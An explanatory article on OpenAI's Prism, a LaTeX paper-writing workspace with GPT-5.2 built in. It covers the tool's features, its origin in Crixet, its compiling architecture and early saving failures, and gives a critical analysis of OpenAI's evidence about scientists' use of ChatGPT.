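# OpenAI Prism: writing scientific papers with GPT-5.2 inside a LaTeX editor

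## What Prism is and what it offered at launch

Prism is OpenAI's free web workspace for writing scientific papers. OpenAI released it on January 27, 2026 and will shut it down on January 1, 2027. The Japanese software site 窓の杜 reported in *OpenAI、科学論文執筆環境「Prism」を2027年1月1日で終了* (2026) that OpenAI will delete any files left in Prism, so users need to export their papers before the shutdown to keep them.

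Prism is a LaTeX editor with a built-in language model that can read and change the paper. LaTeX is the typesetting system in which most mathematicians and physicists write their papers. The editor came from Crixet, a product that OpenAI had acquired, and the model at launch was GPT-5.2.

### LaTeX, compiling and the BibTeX file

In a word processor the author sees the finished page while typing. In LaTeX the author writes plain text with commands in it, and a program turns that source text into a formatted document, usually a PDF. To run the program is to compile the paper. A complete source file can be five lines long:

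```latex
\documentclass{article}
\begin{document}
The mean of $n$ measurements is
\[ \bar{x} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i . \]
\end{document}
```

The first line sets a standard article layout. The second and last lines mark where the text starts and ends. Dollar signs put mathematics inside a sentence, and the bracketed commands on the fourth line set a formula on a line of its own. The compiled PDF shows the words "The mean of *n* measurements is" and, centred below them, an x with a bar over it, an equals sign, a stacked fraction and a large summation sign with its limits above and below. LaTeX chooses the font sizes and positions the symbols. However, a small slip, such as a forgotten closing command, can stop the document from compiling at all, and one mistake often triggers a string of further error messages about code that is correct.

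References live in a second file. A BibTeX file is a plain-text list of works, one entry each, and every entry has a short key that the author makes up:

```bibtex
@inproceedings{viering2019,
  author    = {Viering, Tom and Mey, Alexander and Loog, Marco},
  title     = {Open Problem: Monotonicity of Learning},
  booktitle = {Conference on Learning Theory},
  year      = {2019}
}
```

In the paper, the author types `\cite{viering2019}` where the citation belongs, and near the end adds one command that chooses a reference style and another that names the BibTeX file. Compiling now takes several passes. LaTeX records which keys the paper uses, the BibTeX program looks them up and formats the entries, and LaTeX runs again to insert the citations and bibliography. If a key is mistyped, the PDF shows a question mark instead of a number. BibTeX doesn't check whether the entries are correct, so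 it will format a reference to a nonexistent paper like any other.

Most people who write this way use at least four programs. They find an article in the browser and save it in a reference manager such as Zotero, which exports the BibTeX entry. They write in an editor and compile to see the page. Since ChatGPT arrived, many also keep a chatbot open in another tab. They paste a clumsy paragraph into the chat, copy the reworded version back into the editor, sometimes with a broken command in it, and compile again. The chatbot has only that paragraph to work from, so it can't take into account notation defined earlier in the paper.

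OpenAI set out to fix this routine with Prism. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Prism* (2026), the company described everyday research work as "fragmented across disconnected tools", with researchers losing context and focus each time they switched. That description is fair, but OpenAI did not say how much time the switching takes or compare people writing with Prism to people writing without it.

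### The feature list

At launch, OpenAI showed a screen with the LaTeX source on the left, the compiled paper on the right, and a small box where the author types a request to the model. The announcement listed eight things a researcher could do with Prism.

One Prism feature let users discuss ideas and hypotheses with GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version of the model meant for longer and harder problems. They could already do this in ChatGPT, but in Prism the conversation took place inside the paper.

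The most important feature for writing is drafting and revising with the full document as context. The model has access to the text around a passage and to the paper's equations, citations, figures and overall structure. If an author decides halfway through to write the mean as *m* instead of x̄, the model can look for the old symbol throughout the project, including in figure captions, while a chatbot given one pasted paragraph can change only that paragraph. OpenAI listed work on equations, citations and figures as a separate feature, on the grounds that the model could follow how these elements relate across the paper.

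Prism also makes edits in place. When the user asks for a change, the model writes it directly into the source file. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting and Getting Help in Prism*, the user then chooses between Keep and Undo. In *Prism*, the library of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology identified the end of copying and pasting as the practical gain. It likened the tool to Copilot in Microsoft Word and added that "the underlying technology is not groundbreaking". That seems right, since assistants inside editors were already familiar by January 2026. Prism brought one to writers whose documents are full of commands that an ordinary assistant easily breaks.

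Prism could also search for literature, for example on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, and revise the text based on what it found. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Debuts New Tool for Scientists in Push for AI Discovery* (2026) listed three typical requests: finding related papers to cite, improving the prose, and making a digital version of a handwritten diagram.

Prism can also convert handwritten formulas and diagrams to LaTeX. An author uploads a photo of a whiteboard or notebook page, and the model writes the code for it. Given a photo of the averaging formula above, it should produce something like the fourth line of the example. This saves a minute for a short formula and far more for a diagram, because drawing one in LaTeX requires typing coordinates to place every arrow and label.

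Voice editing was optional, and OpenAI recommended it only for simple changes. Prism also let co-authors, students and advisors work in the same file and see each other's edits and comments in real time. Everything ran in the browser, so nobody had to install LaTeX. Installing it is an obstacle for collaborators who rarely need it.

Co-authoring is the only one of the eight items that needs no AI, and for at least one early user it was the main attraction. "The AI integration is the least useful feature Prism offers," this researcher wrote in a comment quoted in InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches Prism, a Free LaTeX-Native Workspace with Integrated GPT-5.2*. The researcher preferred Prism to Overleaf, the established web editor for LaTeX, because Prism offered unlimited projects and collaborators for free. One comment is weak evidence about users in general, but it is consistent with InfoQ's report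 that authors could write, compile and share without using the AI features.

### Who could use it, and at what price

Prism was free to anyone with a personal ChatGPT account, including accounts on the free plan. OpenAI set no limit on projects, collaborators, or compile time. Unlimited compile time matters for a thesis or any long document with many figures. By contrast, Overleaf's free tier had limits on real-time collaboration and daily quotas for AI features, according to HKUST Library. OpenAI did say that "more powerful AI features" would come to Prism through paid ChatGPT plans over time.

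At launch, Prism was not available on OpenAI's Business, Enterprise and Education plans, which companies and universities buy for their staff. OpenAI promised them access "soon", and around May 2026 still described it on its help page as coming "in the near future". OpenAI seems never to have delivered it, since no announcement appeared between then and the news of the closure.

According to the help page, Prism was also limited to people on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans "who are not and have not been members of a Business or Enterprise workspace". A researcher whose employer had once added her to a company workspace was therefore shut out, even if she had since gone back to a personal account. This was an odd exclusion, since the announcement described access for researchers across institutions and the excluded group included people who already used ChatGPT at work. Companies had another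 reason to hesitate, because the launch post did not spell out the controls a corporate research group would look for, such as audit logs and settings for how long OpenAI keeps data, as the business technology site TechInformed pointed out.

### GPT-5.2 and the models that replaced it

When Prism opened, GPT-5.2 was about seven weeks old and OpenAI's best model for science. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), published on December 11, 2025, presented three versions. Instant was for quick everyday questions, Thinking for long documents and step-by-step mathematics, and Pro for difficult questions where a better answer is worth waiting for.

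For science, OpenAI highlighted GPT-5.2 Thinking's scores of 92.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and 40.3% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level mathematics problems. Neither test has much to do with revising a manuscript, but three other results from the same release are more relevant to that task.

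The first concerns the promise of full-document context. A model can have a whole paper in its input and still fail to retrieve details from it. OpenAI tested this by hiding eight identical requests in a long run of similar ones and asking the model to reproduce the answer to a specific one, such as the fifth. On texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens (word fragments, the units in which models process text), roughly the length of a long article with its LaTeX commands, GPT-5.2 Thinking's output had an average match of 95.3% with the correct answer. GPT-5.1 Thinking, released only weeks earlier, managed 44.0%. Putting the model inside the document therefore became much more practical just before Prism came out. However, the test measures retrieval, so it doesn't show whether the model can do the harder task of detecting that a claim in the abstract is stronger than the result in section four.

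GPT-5.2 Thinking also correctly answered 88.7% of a set of questions about charts from scientific papers when it could run Python code, and 82.1% when it could not. To test factual accuracy, OpenAI had other models check answers to real ChatGPT queries. They found no errors in 93.9% of answers written with web search and 88.0% of those written without it, though the checking models can also be wrong. OpenAI advised users to double check the model's answers for "anything critical," which surely includes a scientific paper.

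OpenAI soon released newer models than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex came out on February 5, 2026, nine days after Prism opened, and GPT-5.4 on March 5, according to the encyclopedia article *GPT-5.2*. In June a user complained on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*, that the model was gone although OpenAI's documentation gave August 10 as its shutdown date. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, between GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models, which came out in November.

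GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 14.6% of the problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery* reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra. In November, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the best model in the world for scientists. The company had described GPT-5.2 in almost the same words eleven months earlier.

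It is less clear which model Prism used in later months. In its help page from around May, OpenAI referred only to "frontier models" without naming any. It had probably moved Prism to a newer model by the August shutdown date. Judgments of Prism's prose or citations from January or February therefore apply to GPT-5.2, and may not hold for what an author got from the same window in October.

### Writing tool or research system

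Prism did not do research itself, though much of the talk around its launch was about AI speeding up discovery. None of its listed features collected data or ran experiments. The announcement mentioned testing hypotheses, but in a chat window this means arguing about a hypothesis, which can expose a bad one but can't confirm a good one. TechInformed accurately called Prism "a workflow play, not autonomous science".

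OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) describes a statistics paper for which the model did the mathematics itself. The paper concerns whether a model fitted to more data reliably gets better. Viering, Mey and Loog (cited in the BibTeX example above) posed an open problem on this in 2019, which led others to a series of cases where the answer is no. One textbook case remained unresolved, in which the data come from a bell curve with a known mean and an unknown spread. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro the problem with no outline or hints, and it produced a proof that more data always helps in this case. They then checked the proof, had outside experts review it, and wrote it up. OpenAI still wrote that such systems "are not independent researchers". In Prism the roles are nearly reversed, since people bring the result and the model helps them write it up.

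Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI for Science, the group that launched Prism, told *MIT Technology Review* that "2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering," in an interview reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil*. He said that programmers who wrote code with AI at the start of 2025 were early adopters, but that twelve months later those who didn't were falling behind. He expected scientists to go through the same change in a year.

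The comparison with software is weak because a paper can't be tested the way code can. A programmer can run code an AI has written, and tests will catch many of its mistakes. Compiling a paper in Prism shows only that the LaTeX is well formed, so even if AI speeds up the drafting, authors and reviewers still have to check whether the claims are true.

In January Weil was cautious about whether AI could make groundbreaking discoveries, saying, "I don't think models are there yet." This was perhaps because the previous October he and colleagues had boasted that GPT-5 had solved several open mathematical problems, then deleted the posts when mathematicians showed that it had only found existing solutions in old papers. By early December 2026, however, OpenAI's science page quoted the mathematician Noga Alon, who called a solution found by one of the company's internal models "an outstanding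 achievement". The model had solved a favourite problem of Paul Erdős that Alon believed every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about. The page, which doesn't mention Prism, is now at Prism's old product address.

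## How Crixet became Prism

Victor Powell started building Crixet as a side project after leaving Meta. In an interview with the podcast *Latent Space* (2026), released on Prism's launch day, he said that he had left about three years earlier and tried several ideas. Crixet was the one people understood as soon as he described it, and he spent about a year and a half on it. Ben's Bites' *Writing research made easy* put the time from idea to OpenAI at under 16 months. By either figure, he started around the middle of 2024.

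By March 2025 Crixet was in beta. Mueller (2025), in *Anyone experienced crixet.com?*, asked other LaTeX users about it because an Overleaf outage had caused him trouble, and he received access overnight. He liked that his Vim keyboard commands worked, that comments and joint editing seemed smoother than in Overleaf, and that he could turn the AI off completely. His first impressions show that Crixet had working collaboration tools long before OpenAI became involved. The blog post *Are there any AlTEXnatives?*, which has screenshots from October 2025, called Crixet "a promising newcomer" among the online alternatives to Overleaf.

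Kevin Weil was looking for a tool like Crixet. His group at OpenAI wanted to put models into the tools scientists already use, and he thought LaTeX editors had barely changed since he was a graduate student. He came across a mention of Crixet on Reddit. He saw no obvious way to find the founder through the site, but he eventually tracked Powell down on Twitter and sent him a message with his phone number. A call, a video meeting and a meeting in San Francisco followed.

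Weil had assumed the company was in stealth. Powell explained that they had worked on the product and neglected nearly everything else. He also admitted that the Reddit post might have been his own.

Reports differ on when OpenAI bought Crixet. Ars Technica dated the purchase to late 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI releases Prism, a Claude Code-like app for scientific research* said OpenAI "is announcing it acquired today" the platform, while TechRadar's *We're still early, but it's clear that AI will play a meaningful* said OpenAI was still acquiring it as part of the launch. OpenAI wrote that it had acquired Crixet, which "has since evolved into Prism". Because that work would have taken some time, OpenAI most likely bought the company in late 2025 and disclosed the deal on January 27, 2026. Engadget's wording also fits this timeline if "today" refers to the announcement. OpenAI gave neither a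 date nor a price.

### Compiling in the browser or on a server

Before OpenAI was involved, Powell made the most important engineering choice, which was whether to compile papers in the author's browser or on a server. The Hacker News user vitalnodo recalled in *Comment by vitalnodo* that Crixet started in the browser and later moved to a server. Powell gave the same account on the podcast.

Running LaTeX in the browser depends on WebAssembly (WASM), a compact, low-level code format that browsers can run nearly as fast as desktop programs. Developers translate an existing program, in this case the TeX engine at the core of LaTeX, into WebAssembly. The browser then downloads the result and runs it inside a web page.

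The instructions for SwiftLaTeX, an open-source project of this kind, show how a compile works. The web page first loads the engine. It then copies the source file, pictures and fonts into a temporary file system in the browser's memory, sets the main file and starts the engine, which returns a PDF and a log. None of these steps requires the paper to leave the author's machine.

With server compiling, the author types and reads in the browser, but the project's files go to a remote computer with a full LaTeX installation. That computer runs the same programs the author would run on a laptop and sends back the PDF and the log.

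Neither browser nor server compiling is always faster. SwiftLaTeX promises faster compiling because its engine runs in the browser. That is plausible for a short article, since nothing has to cross the network and the author doesn't wait behind other users. But the speed then depends on the author's device. A thesis full of diagrams may compile slowly on an old laptop and not at all on a phone, whereas a server's owner can pay for more computing power.

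The cost difference is clearer. When compiling runs in the browser, it uses each user's own processor, and the developer pays for little more than hosting a website. Powell said this let his team work out the design and the AI features early, without investing heavily in servers. Compiling on servers adds a cost that grows with the number of users and the length of their documents. In the Hacker News discussion of the launch, one commenter pointed out that this gets expensive at scale but would be tiny next to OpenAI's total computing needs. This probably explains how OpenAI could offer unlimited compile time for free. The same commenter hesitated to use Prism, doubting that it would still be around in a couple of years, and it will have lasted eleven months.

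Compiling in the browser is also better for privacy, in principle. *TeXbrain, a LaTeX editor that runs pdfTeX in the browser via WASM* describes a student-built site that has no server component and keeps users' files in a folder on their own disk. Prism could not have offered most of its users this privacy even if it had kept compiling in the browser, because a request to GPT-5.2 sends text to OpenAI, and sharing a project normally means storing it somewhere both authors can reach. Only someone working alone, with local files and without the AI, would have kept a manuscript entirely private.

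Package support decided the matter. LaTeX authors rely on thousands of add-on packages for things like tables, slides and chemical formulas, and a journal's template may require a dozen of them. Powell said on the podcast that the browser version eventually "hit a wall". On Hacker News, where he writes as vicapow, he said supporting everything would have meant "simulating an entire linux distribution". He wanted Crixet to handle Beamer, the usual LaTeX system for slides, and LuaLaTeX, a newer engine with a built-in programming language. He also wanted it to run on phones, where the WebAssembly version ran into resource limits.

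Powell did not list the missing pieces, but the comparison with Linux makes sense because LaTeX is a family of programs. A paper may need BibTeX for its references and another program for its index. If it uses the minted package to colour computer code, it also needs Python. These programs can start one another and share a disk on a server, but to run them in a browser, developers have to compile each one to WebAssembly and imitate the parts of the operating system it relies on.

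Abawi's *LaTeX WebAssembly Engine Modernization* describes the same problem in another project, the browser-based editor TeXlyre. TeXlyre originally used SwiftLaTeX's engine, whose WebAssembly version had stopped at the 2020 edition of TeX Live, the standard LaTeX distribution. Packages released after that year failed to compile, and LuaLaTeX was missing. All of TeX Live was too large to be practical in the browser, so Abawi shipped a core and set up a dedicated server for the other packages. The browser fetches these when a document needs them and keeps copies for later use. TeXlyre now compiles with the 2026 edition, including LuaLaTeX.

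So at least part of Powell's problem could be solved with more work. But that work took a grant and changes to three code repositories, and the result still needs a server to supply packages. Abawi reports nothing about phones. Renting servers was quicker for a small company that wanted ordinary papers to compile straight away. Powell said that usage reached an "inflection point" after the switch. He gave no figures, and other improvements may have helped, but compiling more people's papers probably made some difference.

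### The parts of the editor

The left side of Prism's screen, where the author types, relies heavily on Monaco, the code editor component that Microsoft developed for Visual Studio Code. Monaco is a JavaScript library, which is ready-made code that developers can put into their own web pages. Powell called it extremely powerful and "almost entirely undocumented". It comes with coloured commands, warning marks in the margin and side-by-side comparison of two versions of a text, so Prism has the features of a programmer's editor, although Powell was aiming at people who don't want to be programmers. When commenters on Hacker News asked why people wouldn't just use Visual Studio Code with Git, he replied, "You shouldn't have to become a full stack software engineer" to write a paper.

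The PDF preview is on the right. During the podcast demonstration, Weil highlighted a passage and pointed out that the two sides stayed in sync. Neither he nor Powell explained how, but Prism probably uses SyncTeX, as LaTeX editors usually do. While LaTeX builds the PDF, SyncTeX records which line of source produced which spot on the page, so the editor can jump from a sentence in the PDF to its source, or the other way round.

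When two people edit the same paragraph at once, Prism has to merge their changes so that both see the same text. OpenAI has not published how Prism does this. On launch day, one Hacker News user could open a comment but found no way to close or edit it, which is a little odd because Mueller had praised Crixet's comment feature ten months earlier.

Crixet also had its own AI assistant, Chirp. The publishing newsletter PubTech Radar described a video of Powell talking to the assistant about writing a scientific paper, so voice editing predates Prism. According to Engadget, GPT-5.2 Thinking replaced Chirp when Prism launched, and OpenAI stopped offering Crixet separately.

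Not everyone welcomed the change. vitalnodo noted that Prism apparently had no option to disable the AI, whereas Crixet did and also let people share projects without registering. Another former user had never used the AI and saw Crixet simply as a better Overleaf. Such a user could ignore Prism's request box, though this would not turn the AI off.

Weil said the assistant already benefited from what OpenAI had learned building Codex, its coding agent. He expected OpenAI to put the full Codex harness into Prism. A harness is the software around a model that lets it open files, run tools and work through a task in several steps. By about May, OpenAI was telling users about Skills in Prism, such as one for reviewing a paper. Weil had said the harness would bring skills, among other things, so OpenAI had probably done some of the integration by then. When the host asked whether Prism and Codex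 might one day be the same app, Weil answered "Maybe". He thought that as people trusted AI more, they would look less at the document and more at the conversation, and the two designs could converge.

### One request, from instruction to PDF

Weil's demonstration used a paper on black holes by his colleague Alex Lupsasca. Weil asked the model to proofread the introduction paragraph by paragraph and suggest simplifications. The demonstration, the help page and Powell's remarks are enough to reconstruct most of what happens to a request.

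| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The author types an instruction in the box at the bottom of the screen. | Documented: demonstration |
| 2 | Prism makes the project's files available to the model. | Documented: Weil's description |
| 3 | The browser sends the request to OpenAI's servers, where the model runs and returns a set of edits. | Inferred |
| 4 | The editor marks the old wording in red and the proposed wording in green. | Documented: demonstration |
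| 5 | The author chooses Keep or Undo. | Documented: help page |
| 6 | The author compiles, or Prism does so automatically if the author has turned that on. | Documented: demonstration |
| 7 | A server runs LaTeX on the updated files. | Documented: Powell's account |
| 8 | LaTeX repeats its passes and BibTeX formats the references as needed. | Inferred |
| 9 | The preview pane shows the new PDF, or the compile log if something went wrong. | Documented: demonstration and help page |

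Step 2 is uncertain because Weil described it in two ways. He said that Prism puts all the files in context automatically, and a moment later that the model was "looking at the files". Prism may send the complete text with every request, or it may give the model a list of files and let it open the ones it needs. The difference hardly matters for a ten-page article, but in a thesis it could affect whether the model has read the chapter in which the author defined a symbol.

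The server also seems to keep LaTeX's working files between compiles. These files hold section numbers, citation labels and the table of contents, and reusing them can save time, but an outdated file can cause an error unrelated to the author's latest edit. OpenAI told users who wanted to clear the files to reload the page, which forces a clean build.

Step 5 is the only point at which a person has to check the wording, and it is easy to skip. In a demonstration, Weil said "Yolo" and kept all the changes to Lupsasca's introduction at once.

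Weil also showed that several requests can run in parallel, each in its own chat. In one, he had the model turn a photographed diagram into LaTeX code and insert it in the paper. In another, he asked it to verify a symmetry of the black hole equation without editing anything, and in a third, to write lecture notes in a new file. The diagram was nearly right on the first compile, and he then asked the model to move one corner. The notes were six pages long, not the thirty advertised in the episode's blurb. These tasks barely overlapped, and neither man said what Prism does when two chats try to rewrite the same paragraph, so authors would be wise to avoid that.

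### Saving failures after launch

Prism initially used an outside provider to store projects. OpenAI explained on its help page that the provider could not keep up during a surge in use. Some users reopened a project and found that text had disappeared or reverted to an earlier version. OpenAI did not name the provider, give a date or say how many people lost work.

OpenAI responded by moving project saving to an internal system to reduce connection errors and prevent a repeat. It also added safeguards, along with backups about every ten minutes. If the current copy of a paper fails and the latest backup is intact, an author should lose around ten minutes of writing at most. Prism also has a version history, which may let the author restore an older text.

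Projects could also disappear from the list after a page refresh during a provider outage. The files were usually still there, and OpenAI advised users to refresh again and contact support if the projects did not return.

Prism kept the working copy online, so a storage fault could affect the manuscript. Compiling on a server did not cause these failures, since an editor can store files on the author's disk or in the cloud wherever it compiles them. For a document that froze and lost content, OpenAI recommended downloading a ZIP copy before trying to restore anything. The ZIP leaves out comments, and Prism may not be able to reattach them to the right passages even if the text is recovered.

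## How to read OpenAI's evidence that scientists work with ChatGPT

On January 26, 2026, the day before it launched Prism, OpenAI published *AI as a Scientific Collaborator*, a 20-page report on how scientists were using ChatGPT. The report combines usage figures with success stories and requests to the US government. It doesn't mention Prism, but it is the closest OpenAI came at the time to offering evidence that scientists wanted such a tool.

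### Counting advanced messages

OpenAI took a random sample of anonymised ChatGPT conversations from January to December 2025 and looked for "advanced" messages about science and mathematics. It counted a message as advanced if it was oriented toward research and a competent answer would take graduate- or research-level expertise. A request to check a step in a derivation for a paper would presumably qualify, but a school exercise on momentum would not.

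By this count, people sent 5.7 million advanced messages a week at the start of 2025 and nearly 8.4 million at the end, an increase of 47%. In January 2026, nearly 1.3 million people a week were sending them, which makes about 6.5 messages per person per week. OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 800 million users in total, so about one user in 600 sent advanced messages.

OpenAI did not explain how it sorted the messages or how often it sorted them wrongly. Errors matter a lot here because advanced messages are so rare. OpenAI's economists had counted about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, so only about one in 2,000 was advanced. Wrongly marking one ordinary message in 2,000 as advanced would double the count of advanced messages.

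The 47% growth in advanced science messages was also much slower than the growth in ChatGPT's users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 300 million in December 2024 and at more than 800 million in October 2025, an increase of over 160%. Advanced science could have kept its share of all messages only if the average user sent about 45% fewer messages at the end of the year than at the beginning. That is unlikely, so science's share of ChatGPT use almost certainly fell in 2025. Hundreds of millions of people joined that year, and very few of them do research, so the share could fall without scientists losing interest.

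OpenAI also compared advanced users with typical ones. Advanced users sent about 3.5 times as many messages overall and nearly 12 times as many about coding, so coding made up more than three times as large a share of their messages. They asked for an overview of a topic nine times a week on average, against 1.5 times for typical users. That is more than the 6.5 advanced messages they sent, so at least some of the overviews must have been on ordinary topics. The comparison therefore seems to cover everything these people do with ChatGPT, including holiday plans and emails. Heavy users are also more likely to be counted as advanced, because someone who sends a hundred messages a week has more chances to send an advanced one than someone who sends five.

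### Who they were and whether it helped

OpenAI described the advanced users as scientists and mathematicians, from PhD candidates to faculty. But it identified them by the content of their messages, which is weak evidence of someone's job. An engineer at a chip company, a master's student or a retired physicist could send research-level questions. For comparison, OpenAI cited a UNESCO figure that about 0.1% of the world's population are scientists, which is roughly eight million people. Even if all 1.3 million advanced users were scientists, about five in six scientists worldwide would have sent no advanced message in a typical week.

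The fields were also less traditional than the phrase "hard sciences" suggests. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* reports that advanced use was most common in computer science, data science and AI. Axios also reports that the topic with the most users, apparently within mathematics, was structural equation models, a statistical technique popular in psychology and the social sciences. This technique is very different from the frontier proofs to which OpenAI devoted several pages.

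Counting questions doesn't measure the quality of the answers. If a chemist asks the same thing five times because the first four replies were wrong, she adds five messages to the total. OpenAI also didn't compare the work of people who used ChatGPT with similar work done without it. It still concluded that its figures "show how ChatGPT is accelerating advanced research", but they are evidence only that advanced use was growing, not that research got faster or better. Judging whether it got better would require studies of the papers themselves.

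The result most relevant to Prism is that, according to Axios, the largest share of scientists and engineers used ChatGPT for writing and communication, and the smallest for analysis and calculation. Oddly, in its own text, OpenAI emphasised coding, data analysis, mathematical reasoning and literature review, but not writing. If Axios read the breakdown correctly, OpenAI had a good reason to build a writing tool first, since it would serve the most common existing use. However, writing and communication can also include emails, grant applications and reference letters, which don't need a LaTeX editor.

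### Three success stories

OpenAI illustrated the figures with the work of two researchers and a biotechnology company, and described each case in enough detail to show what the model contributed.

Ernest Ryu, a mathematician who studies optimization, first tried ChatGPT in 2023. He asked it to turn word problems, such as scheduling a baseball season, into precise lists of constraints for a solver. It left constraints out and failed on schedules of realistic size. In 2025, reasoning models handled the same problems reliably, so he tried using one for research.

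Ryu chose a question about Nesterov acceleration, a method from 1983 that speeds up the search for a function's lowest point by giving each step some momentum. Mathematicians knew how fast the function's value approaches the minimum, but not whether the points themselves settle in one place. He picked a version of the question that others had attempted but might still have a short proof, and worked on it for three evenings, from eight until midnight.

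The model's first proof contained a calculation mistake. Ryu corrected it, collected the correct steps in an increasingly long prompt, dropped the dead ends and pushed the model towards other approaches. On the third night, the model produced a step that looked different from the rest and led to the proof. Ryu checked the argument more than three times and had a student verify it. With one more prompt, the model extended the result from continuous time, where the mathematics is easier, to the step-by-step algorithm that people use in practice.

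The result is real, and the account is useful because it shows clearly what Ryu did. He chose the problem, recognised the errors and decided what to keep. He estimated that ChatGPT made him three to ten times faster at exploring possible approaches. Taken literally, this means the work would have taken him 36 to 120 hours without ChatGPT instead of twelve, but he didn't do it that way, so there is nothing to check the estimate against.

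The second researcher is Alex Lupsasca, whose black hole paper Weil used to demonstrate Prism. Lupsasca was sceptical at first and found ChatGPT useful only for administrative chores. He changed his mind after it took seconds to calculate the magnetic field at the edge of a black hole, which might take a beginning graduate student hours.

He then gave GPT-5 Pro an equation that describes how a black hole responds to tidal forces. He had recently found hidden symmetries in it, which are transformations that leave the equation's form unchanged, and they explain why one expected tidal effect vanishes. After about 18 minutes, the model returned the same symmetries, which had taken him months to find. Because he already knew the answer, he could judge the output at once. But he also knew which equation to look at and that there was something to find, and working that out is often the hard part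 of research. OpenAI did not state whether his result was already online and available to the model.

Lupsasca's remarks on writing are more relevant to Prism than his work on symmetries. He said that a project often ends with a draft of equations and rough connecting text, which the professor then has to copyedit, especially when the co-authors are writing in a second language. ChatGPT can turn such a draft into clean prose, and he thought AI tools almost always write better than he does.

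The third story is about Retro Biosciences, a company that works on making old cells young again. Four proteins, together called OSKM, can return an adult cell to something like a stem cell, but the process is slow and inefficient, especially in older cells. OpenAI built a model, GPT-4b micro, to propose better versions of the proteins.

The model generated thousands of candidates. The researchers narrowed these to a few hundred, made the DNA for them, used viruses to carry it into human skin cells, and waited 10 to 14 days to see which cells reprogrammed best. For some of the proteins, about half of the model's variants did better than the natural version. In follow-up experiments, the best variants matched or exceeded earlier engineered versions, and the resulting cells passed basic safety checks.

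This story has the best evidence of the three because it was tested in cells, where how impressive a proposal sounds can't affect the result. But it concerns a protein model trained for the purpose, so it shows little about what a scientist can get from ChatGPT and nothing about what a writer can get from Prism.

All three had ties to OpenAI by the time the report came out. Ryu and Lupsasca had joined the company, and Retro was its partner. Altman had also put $180 million of his own money into Retro, as *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2023. OpenAI disclosed the two jobs and the partnership, and there is no sign that anyone made up a result. Selection is a greater problem, because OpenAI presented three projects that went well and did not say how many researchers made similar attempts with ChatGPT and got nothing.

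### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind a huge collection of unsolved problems, some famous and some that few people had tried. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had contributed to solving four of them in early 2026, with numbers 281, 728 and 729 proved and number 397 disproved.

OpenAI described a method in which GPT-5.2 writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and then Aristotle, another company's system, translates it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the translation exposes a gap, the systems try to repair it. OpenAI also said that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had validated the solutions.

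OpenAI had reason to be careful. The claim that Weil had withdrawn the previous October was about ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, had replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Finding the old papers he had missed was useful, but it was not new mathematics. Prism later offered authors the same sort of search.

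Lean would not have prevented that mistake, because it checks only whether a proof is correct. Finding out whether someone has already published the same proof requires searching the literature or asking people who know the field. OpenAI also relayed mathematicians' warning that Erdős problems vary enormously in difficulty. In January, The Decoder reported Tao's estimate that AI could solve only one or two percent of open problems with minimal human help.

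That estimate is now badly out of date. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which OpenAI likened to small research projects, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 31% when the report appeared. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 83% by July, and GPT-6 Astra later came close to a perfect score. In November, OpenAI's *Science* page featured a detailed proof, developed with help from GPT-6 Astra, about a way to define the Standard Model (physicists' theory of the known particles) on a grid of points. Anyone who still doubts in December 2026 that AI can do original mathematics is judging it by the models of a year ago. But stronger models don't make the usage figures better evidence, because they don't show who was using the older model or for what.

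### What OpenAI asked of Washington

The report ends with four requests to the US government, which OpenAI had also put to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI wanted a national programme to teach AI skills in schools, colleges and workplaces. It wanted agencies to release more machine-readable data and Congress to fund the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and datasets for researchers. It asked for faster permits and federal support for data centres and their energy supply. Finally, it proposed that the government allocate frontier AI to researchers, much as observatories allocate telescope time. Scientists might well benefit from all four, but OpenAI sells frontier AI and needs data centres, so it had a commercial interest in presenting ChatGPT as essential to research.

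### ChatGPT for Academic Researchers

On July 29, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, a programme that would give researchers free access to ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) broke the news. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the programme would begin with 10,000 people that summer and grow to 100,000 through 2027. Applicants had to work at a degree-granting university or college with high research activity, verify their affiliation and describe their research. Each could invite up to four colleagues from the same institution. Participants received OpenAI's best models, higher usage limits and a promise that the company would not train on their data by default.

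To show that AI was accelerating research, OpenAI stated in the announcement that roughly 1.3 million people a week used ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics and sent about 8.4 million messages. These are the January figures, but the announcement gives them in the present tense and without a date. It is much more likely that OpenAI copied the old numbers than that advanced use had not grown at all in six months, which would conflict with the claim of rapid adoption in the same passage. The figures should therefore be counted as one piece of evidence, even though they appear in both places.

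The announcement did not mention Prism either. For drafting manuscripts, OpenAI pointed researchers to ChatGPT Work, its mode for longer projects. It also showed LaTeX and Zotero among the tools that ChatGPT and Codex could connect to.

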